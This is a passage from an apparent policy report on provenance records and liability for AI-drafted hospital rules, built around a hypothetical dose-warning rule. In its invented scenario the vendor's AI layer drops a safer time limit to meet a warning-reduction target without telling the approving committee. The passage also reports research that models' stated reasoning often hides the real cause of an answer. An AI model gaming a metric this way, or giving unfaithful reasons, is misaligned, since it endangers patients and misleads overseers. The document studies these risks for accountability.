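DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, comes closest to requiring a reason for every line of code. US and European regulators accept it as a way to show that such software is safe, but companies may propose another method. The standard has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26.

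At the stricter levels, engineers turn the aircraft system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into detailed ones, and then into code. They must be able to trace each piece of code back to a requirement and each requirement forward to the code and tests. Reviewers also check that each stage satisfies the one before it.

For Rule 27, the chain might look like this:

1. Warn the doctor if a dose is dangerous for this patient's kidneys.
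2. Do not show the warning if the kidneys are working normally.
3. Treat the kidneys as working normally if the last test was normal.
4. The code checks the last test result.

The code correctly implements the third line. The time limit was dropped between the second line and the third, and somebody checking that step has a good chance of noticing. But if the second line had been "Do not show the warning if the last test was normal", every later step would match it and the trace would show no error.

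Testing the code would not reveal the omission either, because the required tests cover only the conditions in the code. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes at least *n* + 1 tests for *n* conditions. Rule 27 has two conditions, so three tests can be enough (both true, only the first true, and only the second true), and all three would pass.

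DO-178C does not forbid AI-written code. If people verify the code as thoroughly as they would a colleague's, the company does not normally have to prove that the language model is reliable. If the company wants to rely on the model in place of some of that verification, it must qualify the model as a tool, with evidence that the model works as specified. That would be very difficult for a general language model, because its output can vary and its maker can update it at any time.

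An AI system may also write code that no requirement calls for. The company must remove the code or write a requirement that justifies it, and pass that requirement to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. The company also needs evidence that nothing can accidentally activate old code that does not run in normal use, and Knight could not have produced that evidence for Power Peg.

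The amount of audit work depends on how much code there is, not on how quickly a model produced it. A language model could also write the requirements, tests and trace links, which would make the file look complete with little effort. At the strictest levels, someone other than the developer must perform many of the checks, though a tool can sometimes replace that person. Using the same model to write and check the code would defeat the purpose of independent checking, because the model might miss the same condition twice.

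Software that can be traced to its requirements can still be unsafe if those requirements are wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of false readings from a single sensor. The software did what Boeing had specified, but the specification and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond contained fatal mistakes.

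### What an injured patient could prove from the records

After an injury, most of these records would quickly establish that someone approved a change, and when. That helps the patient defeat a claim that the software changed itself, and helps the vendor argue that the hospital group had the final say. A 20-minute gap between the first and last signatures would be evidence of haste, but would not show whether the committee had discussed old kidney tests.

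Reasons appear mainly in the FDA's impact assessments, the justifications for extra requirements under DO-178C and the AI Act's technical documentation. Manufacturers write most of these documents, often before a particular rule exists. The documents might include the vendor's reasons for thinking its maintenance layer was safe in general but contain nothing about Rule 27. The patient would still need the committee's reasons for thinking the replay was an adequate test, and none of these regimes clearly requires a hospital to record those reasons.

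The records may also be deleted too soon. Suppose the AI Act's duties apply to the maintenance layer, which drafts Rule 27 in January 2029. The patient is injured in March and learns about the missing warning in 2031. The vendor must still have its technical documentation, but it could have lawfully deleted the log of the drafting in July 2029, once the minimum retention period ended. The presumptions against defendants who withhold evidence might therefore not help the patient. A rule can cause harm for as long as it is in use, so a better retention period would start when an organisation stops using the rule, as the SEC's does for written controls.

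| Regime | Who must be named | What to keep, and for how long | What needs fresh approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Each signer, with the meaning of the signature | Audit trail, as long as the record itself | Depends on other FDA rules |
| FDA change plans | People who approve changes under the company's quality system | Plan, tests and failures, for the device's lifetime and at least two years | Significant changes outside the plan, and most changes to the plan |
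| EU Annex 11 (2011) | Whoever enters, changes, confirms or deletes data | Batch records, for at least five years after certification | Changes under the company's own procedure |
| SEC market access rule | Chief executive, who certifies yearly | Written controls, until three years after use ends; reviews, for three years | No regulator's approval; yearly review by the broker |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Who made and who approved each material change | Change records; high-frequency traders' orders, for five years | New algorithms and substantial updates, by a designated person in the firm |
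| US model-risk guidance (2026) | Nobody in particular, though roles should be clear | Adequate documentation, with no set period | Nothing binding; validation usually comes before first use |
| EU AI Act | People who sign the provider's test reports | Logs, for at least six months; technical documentation, for ten years | Substantial modifications not planned in the first assessment |
| DO-178C | Company seeking approval, with independent checks at stricter levels | Requirements, code, tests and trace links, for as long as aviation rules require | Major design changes, by the aviation regulator |

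## Recording where an AI-written rule came from

To find out why Rule 27 has no time limit, the patient's lawyer would need a provenance record, which covers the material, system and instructions that produced a rule and the people who tested and approved it. The audit trails that regulators require would not contain the reason.

### What the record should contain

A full record for one rule has nine parts. The entries below are invented.

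| Part | Entry for Rule 27 | Question from the patient's lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text and its hash | The rule's 19 words, with a code computed from them | Which wording hid the warning? |
| Model and version | Maintenance layer 4.2, on a model released in January 2027 | Whose system wrote it? |
| Instructions and source material | The vendor's prompt, a year of ignored warnings, a dosing handbook | What did the system have to work from? |
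| Earlier drafts | Draft 1, with a 48-hour limit on the kidney test | Did a safer version exist? |
| Acceptance criteria | 30% fewer warnings, no missed serious overdose | Who set the target, and when? |
| Test data and results | 3,000 cases, 12 with rapidly failing kidneys, no missed overdoses | Did the test include patients like my client? |
| Approver | Each committee member, 9 March 2027, 10:00–10:20 | Who approved it, and how quickly? |
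| Deployment date | 15 March 2027, all wards | Was the rule in force that night? |
| Cases decided | 2 April, 3:12 a.m., warning hidden, kidney test six days old | Did the rule affect my client? |

The earlier draft could matter most in court. In this version of events, the maintenance layer wrote Rule 27 with a 48-hour limit, then dropped the limit because the batch fell just short of the 30% target. If the vendor blamed the target, the patient could reply that the vendor's system had produced a safer rule and discarded it without telling the committee. Agent Gym's metadata have no entry for the drafting model, so they would not show whose model had done this.

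The list of cases needs some planning, because hospital software may log the warnings it shows but not the ones it hides. The 40 changes hide 3,050 warnings a month, or 36,600 a year. At two kilobytes each, a year of entries would total about 73 megabytes and cost almost nothing to store.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that existing records are too coarse for assigning responsibility when components that pass review separately cause harm together. This is a reason for a hospital to store the version of the whole rule base with each hidden warning, so that an investigator can look for interactions between rules. Hu and colleagues also want evidence of what each party knew or should have known, to calculate each party's share of responsibility. The vendor's log could include complaints from other hospitals about missing time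 limits, but a court would still have to judge what the vendor should have known.

### Rule 27 in PROV

PROV is a general format for provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define its three basic terms. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. A shortened record for Rule 27 might look like this, where "ex:" marks names that the hospital group has chosen:

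```
entity(ex:draft1, [ ex:sha256="5be0..." ])
entity(ex:rule27, [ ex:sha256="9c41..." ])
entity(ex:kidneytest, [ ex:taken="2027-03-27" ])
agent(ex:layer, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
agent(ex:chair, [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])
agent(ex:group, [ prov:type='prov:Organization' ])

activity(ex:redraft, 2027-03-01T14:00:00, 2027-03-01T14:02:00)
used(ex:redraft, ex:draft1)
used(ex:redraft, ex:criteria)
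wasGeneratedBy(ex:rule27, ex:redraft)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:rule27, ex:draft1)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:redraft, ex:layer, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:layer, ex:group, ex:redraft)

used(ex:replay, ex:rule27)
used(ex:replay, ex:cases3000)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:results, ex:replay)

activity(ex:meeting, 2027-03-09T10:00:00, 2027-03-09T10:20:00)
used(ex:meeting, ex:results)
used(ex:meeting, ex:rule27)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:approval, ex:meeting)
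wasAssociatedWith(ex:meeting, ex:chair, -)

activity(ex:check, 2027-04-02T03:12:00, 2027-04-02T03:12:00)
used(ex:check, ex:rule27)
used(ex:check, ex:kidneytest)
```

The lawyer would work backwards from the end. The software's check at 3:12 a.m. used Rule 27 and an old kidney test. Rule 27 came from a two-minute redraft of an earlier draft, which the lawyer can now ask to see. The committee met for 20 minutes with the results and the text in front of it. If the members had opened only the results, the record would not link the meeting to the text of Rule 27.

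Whoever writes the record can influence who appears responsible. In this record, the maintenance layer acts on behalf of the hospital group, but the group might prefer to record it as acting for the vendor, because in PROV whoever delegates a task "retains some responsibility for the outcome". PROV lets several parties describe the same thing in separate named bundles, each with its own author, so a court could compare the vendor's account with the group's. Calling software an agent in PROV has no legal effect, so it would not make the maintenance layer an agent in the sense of the *Restatement*.

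Even a full record would not answer all of the lawyer's questions. It would not show why the committee thought 3,000 cases were enough, unless somebody had written the reason down, or whether the doctor would have heeded the warning.

### How hashes and signatures reveal tampering

After the injury, the hospital group might be tempted to add a time limit to its stored copy of Rule 27 and pretend it had always been there. A signed log makes this hard to hide:

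1. A program computes a hash of each entry. A hash is a short code that depends on every character of the input. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters, and adding "within 48 hours" to the rule would change the code completely.
2. The program includes the previous entry's hash in the calculation, so that *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ). If somebody alters the first entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one built into the second.
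3. The person or system that made the entry signs its hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but cannot forge one.
4. The group regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator or a timestamping service.

The last step is necessary because someone who controls the whole log and its keys could alter the first entry and recompute the rest of the chain in seconds. The new chain would be consistent, but would not match the hash the outsider holds.

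Git, the program that most software developers use to track changes, links versions by their hashes, so a hospital that keeps its rules in Git has part of this protection. Larger logs often arrange the hashes in a tree, so that about 20 hashes are enough to prove that one entry is in a log of a million. The group could prove that the log contains the patient's hidden warning without revealing any other entry.

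None of this makes the entries true or complete. If the maintenance layer never logged draft 1, the chain would be intact without it.

### Checking that the tested rule is the installed rule

A hospital also needs to know that the text it tested is the text it approved and installed. In-toto, which researchers at New York University developed for software, checks this kind of sequence. The project owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs an attestation, a statement containing the hashes of the step's inputs and outputs. A program then verifies that the right party signed each step and that the output of one step matches the input of the next.

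For Rule 27, the steps would be drafting, replay, approval and installation. If an engineer tidied the wording after the replay, the hash at approval would not match the hash at replay, and the program would refuse to install the rule. Comparing hashes would also have helped Knight Capital by revealing that one of its eight servers lacked the new code.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that began at Google, grades how far one can trust such statements about how a program was built. Build level 1 requires a provenance statement. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to keep its signing key away from the people and programs whose builds it runs, so they can't easily forge the statement. A hospital could likewise have a test server sign its replay results with a key that neither the committee nor the maintenance layer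 can reach.

Rule 27 could pass all these checks, because in-toto and SLSA protect a process against interference and nobody interfered with this one.

### Bills of materials and C2PA

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. The two main formats now cover AI. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. Both have fields for details such as a model's training data, performance measures and known limitations.

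A bill of materials would describe the maintenance layer, and each rule's record could point to the version of the bill that was current when the layer drafted the rule. This is most useful after somebody discovers a fault. If another hospital found that the January 2027 model often dropped time limits, the vendor could search for all the rules that model had drafted and have customers recheck them. However, the bill can include only what suppliers disclose. A vendor that buys access to a closed model may be able to list the model's name but little about its training data.

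C2PA, a standard from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, records the origin of images, video and audio. It attaches a signed manifest to a file, with a hash of the content, a list of source files and a history of edits, and the manifest can record that an AI model produced the content. Much of this would suit a rule, but C2PA's standard vocabulary covers actions such as cropping a picture and has no terms for a replay of past cases or a committee's approval. A hospital could invent its own terms, but other organisations' software could not interpret them. A manifest also describes a file only up to signing, while the record for Rule 27 has to grow each time the rule hides a warning. And if somebody copies the rule's 19 words into the dose-warning software, the manifest may not be copied with them.

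### The Linux kernel's disclosure tag

Programmers have tried simpler ways of recording AI's part in their work. The best-documented attempt comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In 2025, its developers debated whether to label patches (changes to the code) written with AI. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, one developer called such labels "just free advertising" for the tools. Another, Kees Cook, came to favour them because the project might one day need to find every patch made with a particular tool.

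From early 2026, the kernel project asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag with the model's name and version. In July, Corbet (2026) circulated a proposal, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, to replace the model's name with "LLM", which would mean the tag no longer did what Cook had wanted. Corbet also noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags altogether. Chehab (2026) quotes an email in which Theodore Ts'o, another developer, supported dropping the model's version because some contributors might use unreleased products whose names were secret.

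In October, the kernel's leading developers agreed to drop the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 patches (about 10%) in the latest cycle carried the tag, although one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash if they admitted using AI. If AI had helped with half of the patches, the tag would have identified only a fifth of those, and 44% of the untagged patches would also have involved AI.

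Linux kernel contributors should now use the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, to explain how they made them. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that nobody will be able to tell readily whether AI-written code caused a defect. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, cares more about whether contributors understand what they submit. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) notes that they must still take full responsibility for it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify the right to contribute the code.

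Torvalds' position settles who is responsible for a patch, but it doesn't help anyone find the other patches that a faulty model wrote. The tag's failure is also weak evidence against provenance records for decision rules, because the kernel relied on volunteers working on their own computers to report their own AI use. A hospital group controls the software that drafts its rules and can have it write the record automatically.

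### Agent Trace and similar tools

Several projects automatically record where program code came from. *Agent Trace* (2026), from the AI code editor company Cursor, is an open format for recording whether lines in a file came from a person, an AI system, both or an unknown source. To find the origin of a line, a developer looks up the revision that last changed it, opens the trace for that revision, and finds the range that contains the line. The trace can include the model's name and a link to the conversation that produced the code.

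Agent Trace would cover the second, third and perhaps fourth parts of Rule 27's record. It has no standard field for acceptance criteria, test results or an approver, and it deliberately excludes judgements about quality. The model's name and the link to the conversation are optional. The link is also fragile evidence because it stops working if the host deletes the conversation. The format can include hashes, but its examples use short, fast ones meant for tracking code that moves within or between files. Someone could construct different text with the same hash, so these hashes would not replace SHA-256 in a dispute.

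The format is still immature. It remained a request for comments at version 0.1.0 in November 2026, and its own sample records are invalid because its rules accept only two-part version numbers. *Agent Trace* (2026), an April assessment by the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports early interest from teams and rates the format "Assess", meaning worth exploring. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* demonstrates a working version and notes that the project's introduction lists Cognition and Google's Jules.

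Other tools fill some of the gaps. agentdiff signs each record and includes an excerpt from the prompt. Birkholz and Heldt (2026) have drafted a format that combines the record of what an agent wrote with a replayable record of the session. Git AI's developers reject detecting AI-written code afterwards and instead have coding agents report which lines they wrote. This should work better than guessing, but if a programmer pastes in text from a chatbot, the tool may have nothing to report.

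No one appears to have independently tested how accurate these records are. This is a general weakness of the field. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring them.

### Recording whom an agent acts for

If a maintenance layer logs in with a pharmacist's password, the hospital's log will record the change as the pharmacist's. Delegation schemes prevent this confusion. Under a 2020 internet standard for exchanging access tokens, a token can name both the person who granted authority and the program using it. If that program passes the task to another, the token can list the earlier program too. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending existing login standards in this way for AI agents, with an identity for each agent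 and explicit limits on what it may do.

A token for the maintenance layer might name the committee's chair, let the layer draft and test rules until the end of March, and forbid it from installing them. If Rule 27 took effect without approval, the log would show that the layer had exceeded its authority or that somebody had given it too much.

Large companies and standards bodies have taken up the idea. Microsoft announced identities for agents in its Entra login service in May 2025, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments in February 2026 on applying existing identity standards to agents. There are few public figures on how many organisations use agent identities. Such a token would have changed little in the Rule 27 case, because everyone acted within their authority.

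### Whether the approver understood the rule

A digital signature proves that someone used the pharmacist's key. Like a handwritten signature, it doesn't prove that she understood the rule. The software could also record which files she opened, how long she kept them open and what questions she asked. This would help a little, but she could still open a file without reading it.

Testing the reviewers is a better approach because it would provide evidence of their competence, which a signature cannot. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. A hospital could similarly plant faulty drafts among the real ones and remove them before installation. If the committee caught eight of 20 planted faults in a year, the hospital would know before a patient was injured that the committee's approval was poor evidence of safety. Reviewers may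 resent being tested, and planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

### Whether the model's reasons are the real ones

The maintenance layer might attach a reason to Rule 27, such as "Normal kidney function makes this warning unnecessary," but that may not be why the model left out the time limit. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a model changed its answer to match a hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but an investigator could not assume so.

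In PROV, an activity can use something without the result deriving from it. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes paint that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, a record that the dosing handbook was in the prompt does not prove that the handbook influenced Rule 27.

An investigator can test the model's stated reason instead of accepting it. With the original prompt and model, the investigator could generate the rule 100 times with the 30% target and 100 times without it. If 80 of the drafts without the target had a time limit and only 15 of the drafts with it did, the target would be a likely cause of the omission, whatever reason the model gave. The experiment is possible only if somebody kept the prompt and the model is still available.

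### Running the model again

The model that wrote a rule will often be unavailable later, because developers retire old models. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that developers also change models and safety settings after release, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later.

Even the same model can give different outputs for the same prompt, partly because most systems use some randomness in choosing words. In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab turned this randomness off and sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times. He still got 80 different answers, because the server's arithmetic varied slightly with how many requests it was handling at once. After he rewrote the calculations to remove this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

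Most of the lawyer's questions don't require rerunning the model, because anyone can still run Rule 27 itself on the patient's data. The record needs to preserve what the model wrote on 1 March, but not the means to generate it again. Rerunning the model matters only for finding out why it wrote the rule, and the range of answers from 100 runs is more informative for that than one exact copy. A hospital that wants to be able to rerun the model could require the vendor to keep it available for as long as its rules are in use. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights (the stored numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but that does not give a hospital or a court access to them.

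### Personal data and trade secrets

The record for Rule 27 refers to 3,000 patients in the replay and to everyone whose warning the rule later hid. A log that nobody can alter conflicts with the duty to delete personal data that an organisation no longer needs. The usual solution is to store the medical data separately, under strict access controls, and put only hashes in the log. The hospital can then delete a patient's data without breaking the chain, though it can no longer rerun the replay for that patient.

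A plain hash does not protect a patient number well enough, because a fast computer can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers in seconds and find the match. The hospital therefore needs to add a long, secret random value to each number before hashing it.

Vendors can reasonably keep their prompts from competitors and still disclose them to a patient's lawyer, because courts regularly let lawyers and experts see confidential documents on condition that they do not share them. The EU's Product Liability Directive requires courts to protect trade secrets when they order disclosure. A vendor could also deposit its prompts with an independent party and put their hashes in the hospital's log. The hospital would not see the prompts, but a court could later confirm that the vendor had not changed them.

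### Fear of creating evidence

An organisation's lawyers may advise it to keep as few records as possible. Draft 1 would embarrass the vendor, and a note reading "short of target, time limit removed" could make it lose the case. If the maintenance layer had never saved its drafts, the patient might never learn that a safer version had existed.

Records also protect careful organisations. If a committee had asked the vendor about old kidney tests and received a false assurance, it would want proof that it had asked. The EU's presumption of a defect gives companies another reason to keep the records the law requires. American law gives them less reason. Federal courts can punish a party for losing electronic records it should have preserved for a lawsuit, but this has little effect on a company that never created them.

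The law could also protect frank discussion without hiding the facts. A 2005 US statute generally privileges analyses that hospitals prepare for and send to patient safety organisations, but not the underlying medical records. A similar division would give the patient the drafts, tests and approvals behind Rule 27 and keep the committee's later review of its own mistakes confidential.

These answers will not persuade an organisation that expects its records to look bad. It benefits from keeping no records, so a voluntary scheme will mostly attract organisations with less to hide. A legal duty to keep the same basic record for every rule would remove that advantage, at least for organisations that a regulator inspects.

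## How responsibility could be divided

With a complete provenance record, a court could see who drafted, tested and approved Rule 27, but it would still have to decide who should answer for the injury and who should pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because model developers, application builders, deployers and users all play some part in what goes wrong.

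Scholars and lawmakers have proposed five main ways to divide responsibility. An organisation could name one person to answer for each rule. The law could make the deployer pay for harm even if it was not careless. It could instead place that same liability on the vendor or model developer. Courts could divide liability according to each party's control and knowledge. A fund or an insurer could compensate the victim regardless of fault.

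### A named person answers

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, July 2026) proposes five principles for officials who use language models to make policy: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under the accountability principle, a specific person is responsible for each decision a model contributed to and cannot pass that responsibility to the model.

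Naming a responsible person gives people affected by a decision somebody to question. The patient harmed by Rule 27 could ask that person why the rule had no time limit, instead of writing to a committee whose members might each blame the others.

But Fourie and colleagues think accountability is possible only where control and rigour already exist, which means that people choose what the model does, can still do the work without it, and check its output against original sources. A pharmacist who has to approve 200 changes a day can't do that. Naming her as the accountable person anyway would make her a moral crumple zone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticises current law for already having this effect, because it exposes the person who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the layer that caused the error.

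A named person also usually can't afford to compensate people harmed by a rule. Few pharmacists could pay an injured patient $500,000, and CRAFT does not deal with compensation. The proposal settles who must explain a rule and perhaps who faces discipline, but a separate proposal is needed to settle who pays.

### The deployer pays, even if it was careful

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission proposed a fault-based law instead, which it later withdrew. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), a reprint from The Conversation, argues that strict liability for AI operations would shift risk from society to the companies that hope to profit.

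*The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) explains the economic case for strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a court has to decide how much care would have been enough. Under strict liability, the company works this out for itself, because it saves money by taking every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. In the earlier negligence example, a precaution costing $16,000 would have prevented $80,000 of expected harm. A hospital group that had to pay for every injury would have wanted to take that precaution even if no court could find it careless. It might also stop using AI for rules that remain dangerous however carefully people test them.

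Under strict liability, the hospital group would pay for all the harm its rules caused but receive only some of the benefits, since patients also gain when doctors notice the warnings that matter. Buiten and colleagues warn that strict liability may therefore reduce the use of AI below what would be best for society.

*Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) models a manufacturer that chooses the quality of an algorithm and sells its predictions to an operator, whose decision may injure a third party. The victim cannot affect the risk. Making the operator strictly liable works well if she judges the algorithm's accuracy correctly. She will pay more for a better algorithm because it exposes her to fewer claims, so the manufacturer has a reason to improve it.

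This fails if the operator overrates the algorithm. Suppose each wrong prediction does $100,000 of harm, and the manufacturer could cut the error rate from 4% to 2% at a cost of $1,000 per use. The improvement would prevent $2,000 of harm per use. But the operator believes that the error rate is only 1% and would fall to 0.5%, so she will pay only $500 more per use. The manufacturer would lose money on the improvement, so it doesn't make it. (The numbers are invented, but the bias takes the form that Obidzinski and Oytana suggest.) The committee that approved Rule 27 may well have overrated its maintenance layer in this way.

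### The vendor or model developer pays, even if it was careful

*Acting with AI* (2026) names the legal scholars Vladeck and Morgan among those who favour strict or product liability for harm done by AI. Vladeck argued in 2014 that advanced AI systems fit the law of agents so badly that strict liability might be the only stable solution. A New Jersey bill introduced in October would apply strict liability to chatbots, making providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*).

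Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The Trump administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to lead to conflicts over who pays.

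The main reason to hold the maker responsible is its control over the system. Buiten and colleagues argue that as AI systems become more autonomous, accidents depend less on the user's care and more on the maker's design. The maker can also correct a fault once for all its customers. In the October debate that Stanciuc describes, a Green member of the European Parliament answered the complaint that liability discourages innovation by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

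However, a hospital that never pays has less reason to check. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, the operator can make a "judgement effort" before acting on a prediction. She works out what she would gain from the risky choice if the prediction were right and if it were wrong, but does not verify the prediction itself. This takes time and sometimes leads her to choose the safe option. If the manufacturer pays for all the harm, the effort saves her no money, so she never makes it. The model leaves out conscience and reputation, which give real doctors and committees other reasons to make the effort.

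Obidzinski and Oytana suggest two remedies. One is to give the operator just enough of the liability to keep her thinking and leave the rest with the manufacturer. The other is a negligence rule under which the manufacturer is fully liable if the algorithm's quality falls below a legal standard, and the operator is fully liable if it doesn't. The negligence rule generally produces the best result in their model. To apply it, a court would need to set a standard for maintenance layers and measure a vendor's product against it.

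### Why the best rule may change as AI improves

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who decides whether to pay for an AI system that sometimes hallucinates (gives a plausible answer based on false information). She can check its answers at a cost, but checking catches only some hallucinations. She cares about her reputation even if someone else pays for the harm. The developer can invest in accuracy, but customers can't see how much it has invested.

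Because of that last assumption, the developer does not invest in accuracy when the operator is strictly liable, even if the operator has no bias. Nobody will pay extra for an improvement they can't see. A liable developer does invest, but the operator may then check too little. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be better only if it makes the operator check and the checking is worth its cost. Once the technology is accurate enough, the operator would trust it without checking under either rule, so developer liability is always better.

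In the paper's example, which uses made-up values for costs and harms, operator liability is better when the system starts out reliable between roughly 14% and 65% of the time, and developer liability is better above that. In the model, an unreliable answer is still right half the time by chance, so a system that is 65% reliable gives the right answer about 83% of the time. The percentages don't describe any real product, but the shift from operator to developer liability matters for legislators, who may need to revisit a liability rule as models improve.

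One surprising result is that the developer may invest less in preventing hallucinations if experts become better at spotting them. Another is that developer liability can make a doctor too cautious. If she knows she won't check the system and fears for her reputation, she may avoid using it even where it would help.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the expert has checked the decision. This encourages the expert to check, but a court would need proof of the check, and for some low-risk decisions the expert might check only to shift liability to the developer. Similarly, a hospital committee could hold a 20-minute meeting only to have a record of it.

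In the model, operator liability would give the best result if customers could see how accurate the system was. A public record of how often each vendor's drafts omitted safety conditions would therefore strengthen the case for holding deployers liable. Both models are theoretical and assume one maker and one operator, and neither includes a committee whose single approval affects thousands of patients.

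### Shares that follow control and knowledge

The law could instead divide the loss among everyone who could have prevented it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work to argue that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can each reduce it, exempting one of them encourages that party to spend too little on safety. *Acting with AI* proposes that courts examine how people and the AI system worked together, and that they not treat missing evidence as neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logs.

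Colorado has adopted a version of this for discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, an official summary of a 2026 act, explains that the act gives individuals no new right to sue but sets how fault is divided between developers and deployers in discrimination cases. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* adds that fault is divided according to relative responsibility. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. Neither party can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. The act covers decisions about insurance claims, health care and public benefits, but the patient in the Rule 27 case could not rely on its rules for dividing fault because the injury did not involve discrimination.

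Dividing the loss can weaken everyone's reason to take care. In an example from Buiten and colleagues, an accident would do €1 million of harm. Its probability is 3% if two companies both take care and 5% if either does not, so taking care together reduces the average harm by €20,000. This is worth the €18,000 it would cost, €15,000 for one company and €3,000 for the other. But if the companies split any damages equally, the first would save only €10,000 by spending €15,000, so it won't take care.

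The proposed remedy is to charge each careless company €400,000 after an accident. A 5% chance of paying €400,000 costs €20,000 on average, so each company would face the full cost of its carelessness. But a court would have to know both probabilities, and even if both companies paid, the victim would still be €200,000 short.

Rule 27 is different because either the vendor or the committee could have prevented the harm alone by taking care. For cases like this, Buiten and colleagues favour making one party liable, ideally the one that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and letting the two bargain over who takes the precaution.

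Juries may also divide fault badly. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the US to act as jurors in invented cases involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of data. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Then they learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and divided the fault again. In the first round, 36% of them blamed the AI system. In the second, some of that blame went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on how the researchers counted. In the Rule 27 case, the patient did nothing that a jury could blame, but it might assign some of the fault to the doctor.

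Proportionate liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share, also leaves the victim uncompensated for any share that a defendant can't pay. If the vendor owed 40% of $500,000 and went bankrupt, the patient would lose $200,000. Joint liability, which the EU's Product Liability Directive uses, would let the patient collect the full $500,000 from the hospital group. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that US law could make anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly liable. In their study, telling participants about such rules rarely changed the result, which suggests that juries would not resist them.

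### Calculating the shares for Rule 27

Hu and colleagues propose a formula for the shares. They measure each party's causal contribution, *κ* (kappa), as

*κ* = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | the same events without that party's decisions)

A party's *κ* counts only if a reasonably informed person in its role should have foreseen the harm, so a company cannot reduce its share by staying ignorant. Shares are proportional to the *κ* values that count. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions that could have closed the gap through standards, certification, monitoring or compensation but did not.

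Suppose a patient with failing kidneys has a 1% risk of an overdose if the warning appears and a 10% risk if Rule 27 hides it. A diligent review would have stopped the rule 60% of the time, and a better test 90% of the time. These figures are invented.

| Decision | Comparison | *κ* | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, by the vendor's system | No Rule 27 | 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 | 40% |
| Approval, by the committee | A diligent review | 0.60 × 0.09 = 0.054 | 24% |
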